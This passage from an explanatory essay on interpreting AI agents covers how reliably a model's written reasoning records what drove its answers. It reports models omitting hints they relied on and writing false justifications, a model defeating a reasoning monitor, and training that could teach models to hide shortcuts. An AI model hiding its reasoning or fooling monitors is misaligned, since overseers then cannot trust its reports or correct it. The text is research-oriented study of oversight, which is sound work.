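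A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

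According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. Leaving out the hint therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning was only for show, because reasoning can help produce the answer and still be an incomplete record. Similarly, the plotter's pencil lines on the *Palau* were essential to fixing the ship's position, but they didn't show why he had chosen the church spire.

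Training could make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. If developers penalized a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut, it might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts without taking any fewer. Anyone who counted only the mentions would then overestimate the improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's safety report on the model of that name, in which Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, the programs that check what a model writes and does, so that they can keep finding problems in its reasoning.

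A model may be less able to hide its reasoning when it needs the text to solve the problem. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. We would expect this if the model relies more on the written text for those tasks.

Other results suggest the same. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests of whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, and models in general did worse on harder tasks. But some of these failures may have had nothing to do with the models needing the reasoning text. For example, GPT-5.2 detected that it had used the forbidden word "XOR", then used it four more times.

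### Should an explanation start from the model or the whole agent?

One reason to start from the model is that it selects the tools and their inputs. The calculator would have multiplied any two numbers it received. A model also keeps some of its dispositions when the scaffold changes, as GPT-6 Astra's consistent lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests. Training changes the model, so a developer may have to retrain it to remove a bad habit from many products at once.

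Studies of a model's internals are well suited to finding such habits, but most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models whose activations anyone can examine. Gong and colleagues also used only one scaffold to study how the tendency to call a tool arises, and they didn't test whether the calls completed the task. Their pattern μ may explain why an agent used its calculator, but not whether the agent got the right answer.

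*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues for starting from the whole agent, because explanations of separate components can't reveal failures that arise from their interactions over time. It calls for methods that trace causes through a run of many steps and follow errors as they spread. Some of these methods already exist. Replaying a run with one change tests a cause directly, and Deng and colleagues' method traces which earlier results each step used.

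The argument holds for the group order that an agent paid for before reading another agent's message. Even a complete record of the agent's activations would not reveal a message that hadn't reached it. But internals may still help to explain a team's failure. In the sepsis experiment, they might show why each programmer left the testing to someone else.

A more complete record of an agent isn't always more useful. Exame reports a British test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation, and 51 per cent when it also received the full written reasoning. The reasoning may have made some violations look acceptable, but OpenAI didn't explain the result or say how many records the test used.

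If the club's quote is wrong, the record might show that the notes contained the wrong price, the calculator returned the wrong product, or the model entered 1,874 badges instead of 1,847. Someone should correct the file in the first case and repair the calculator in the second, where the model's activations might also explain why the agent accepted the result. A compulsory check in the scaffold might catch the next such error without any change to the model.

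If the model entered the wrong number of badges, its activations might explain the mistake, and retraining might make such mistakes less common. Someone would still have to run the agent in another scaffold to find out whether it would make the same mistake there.
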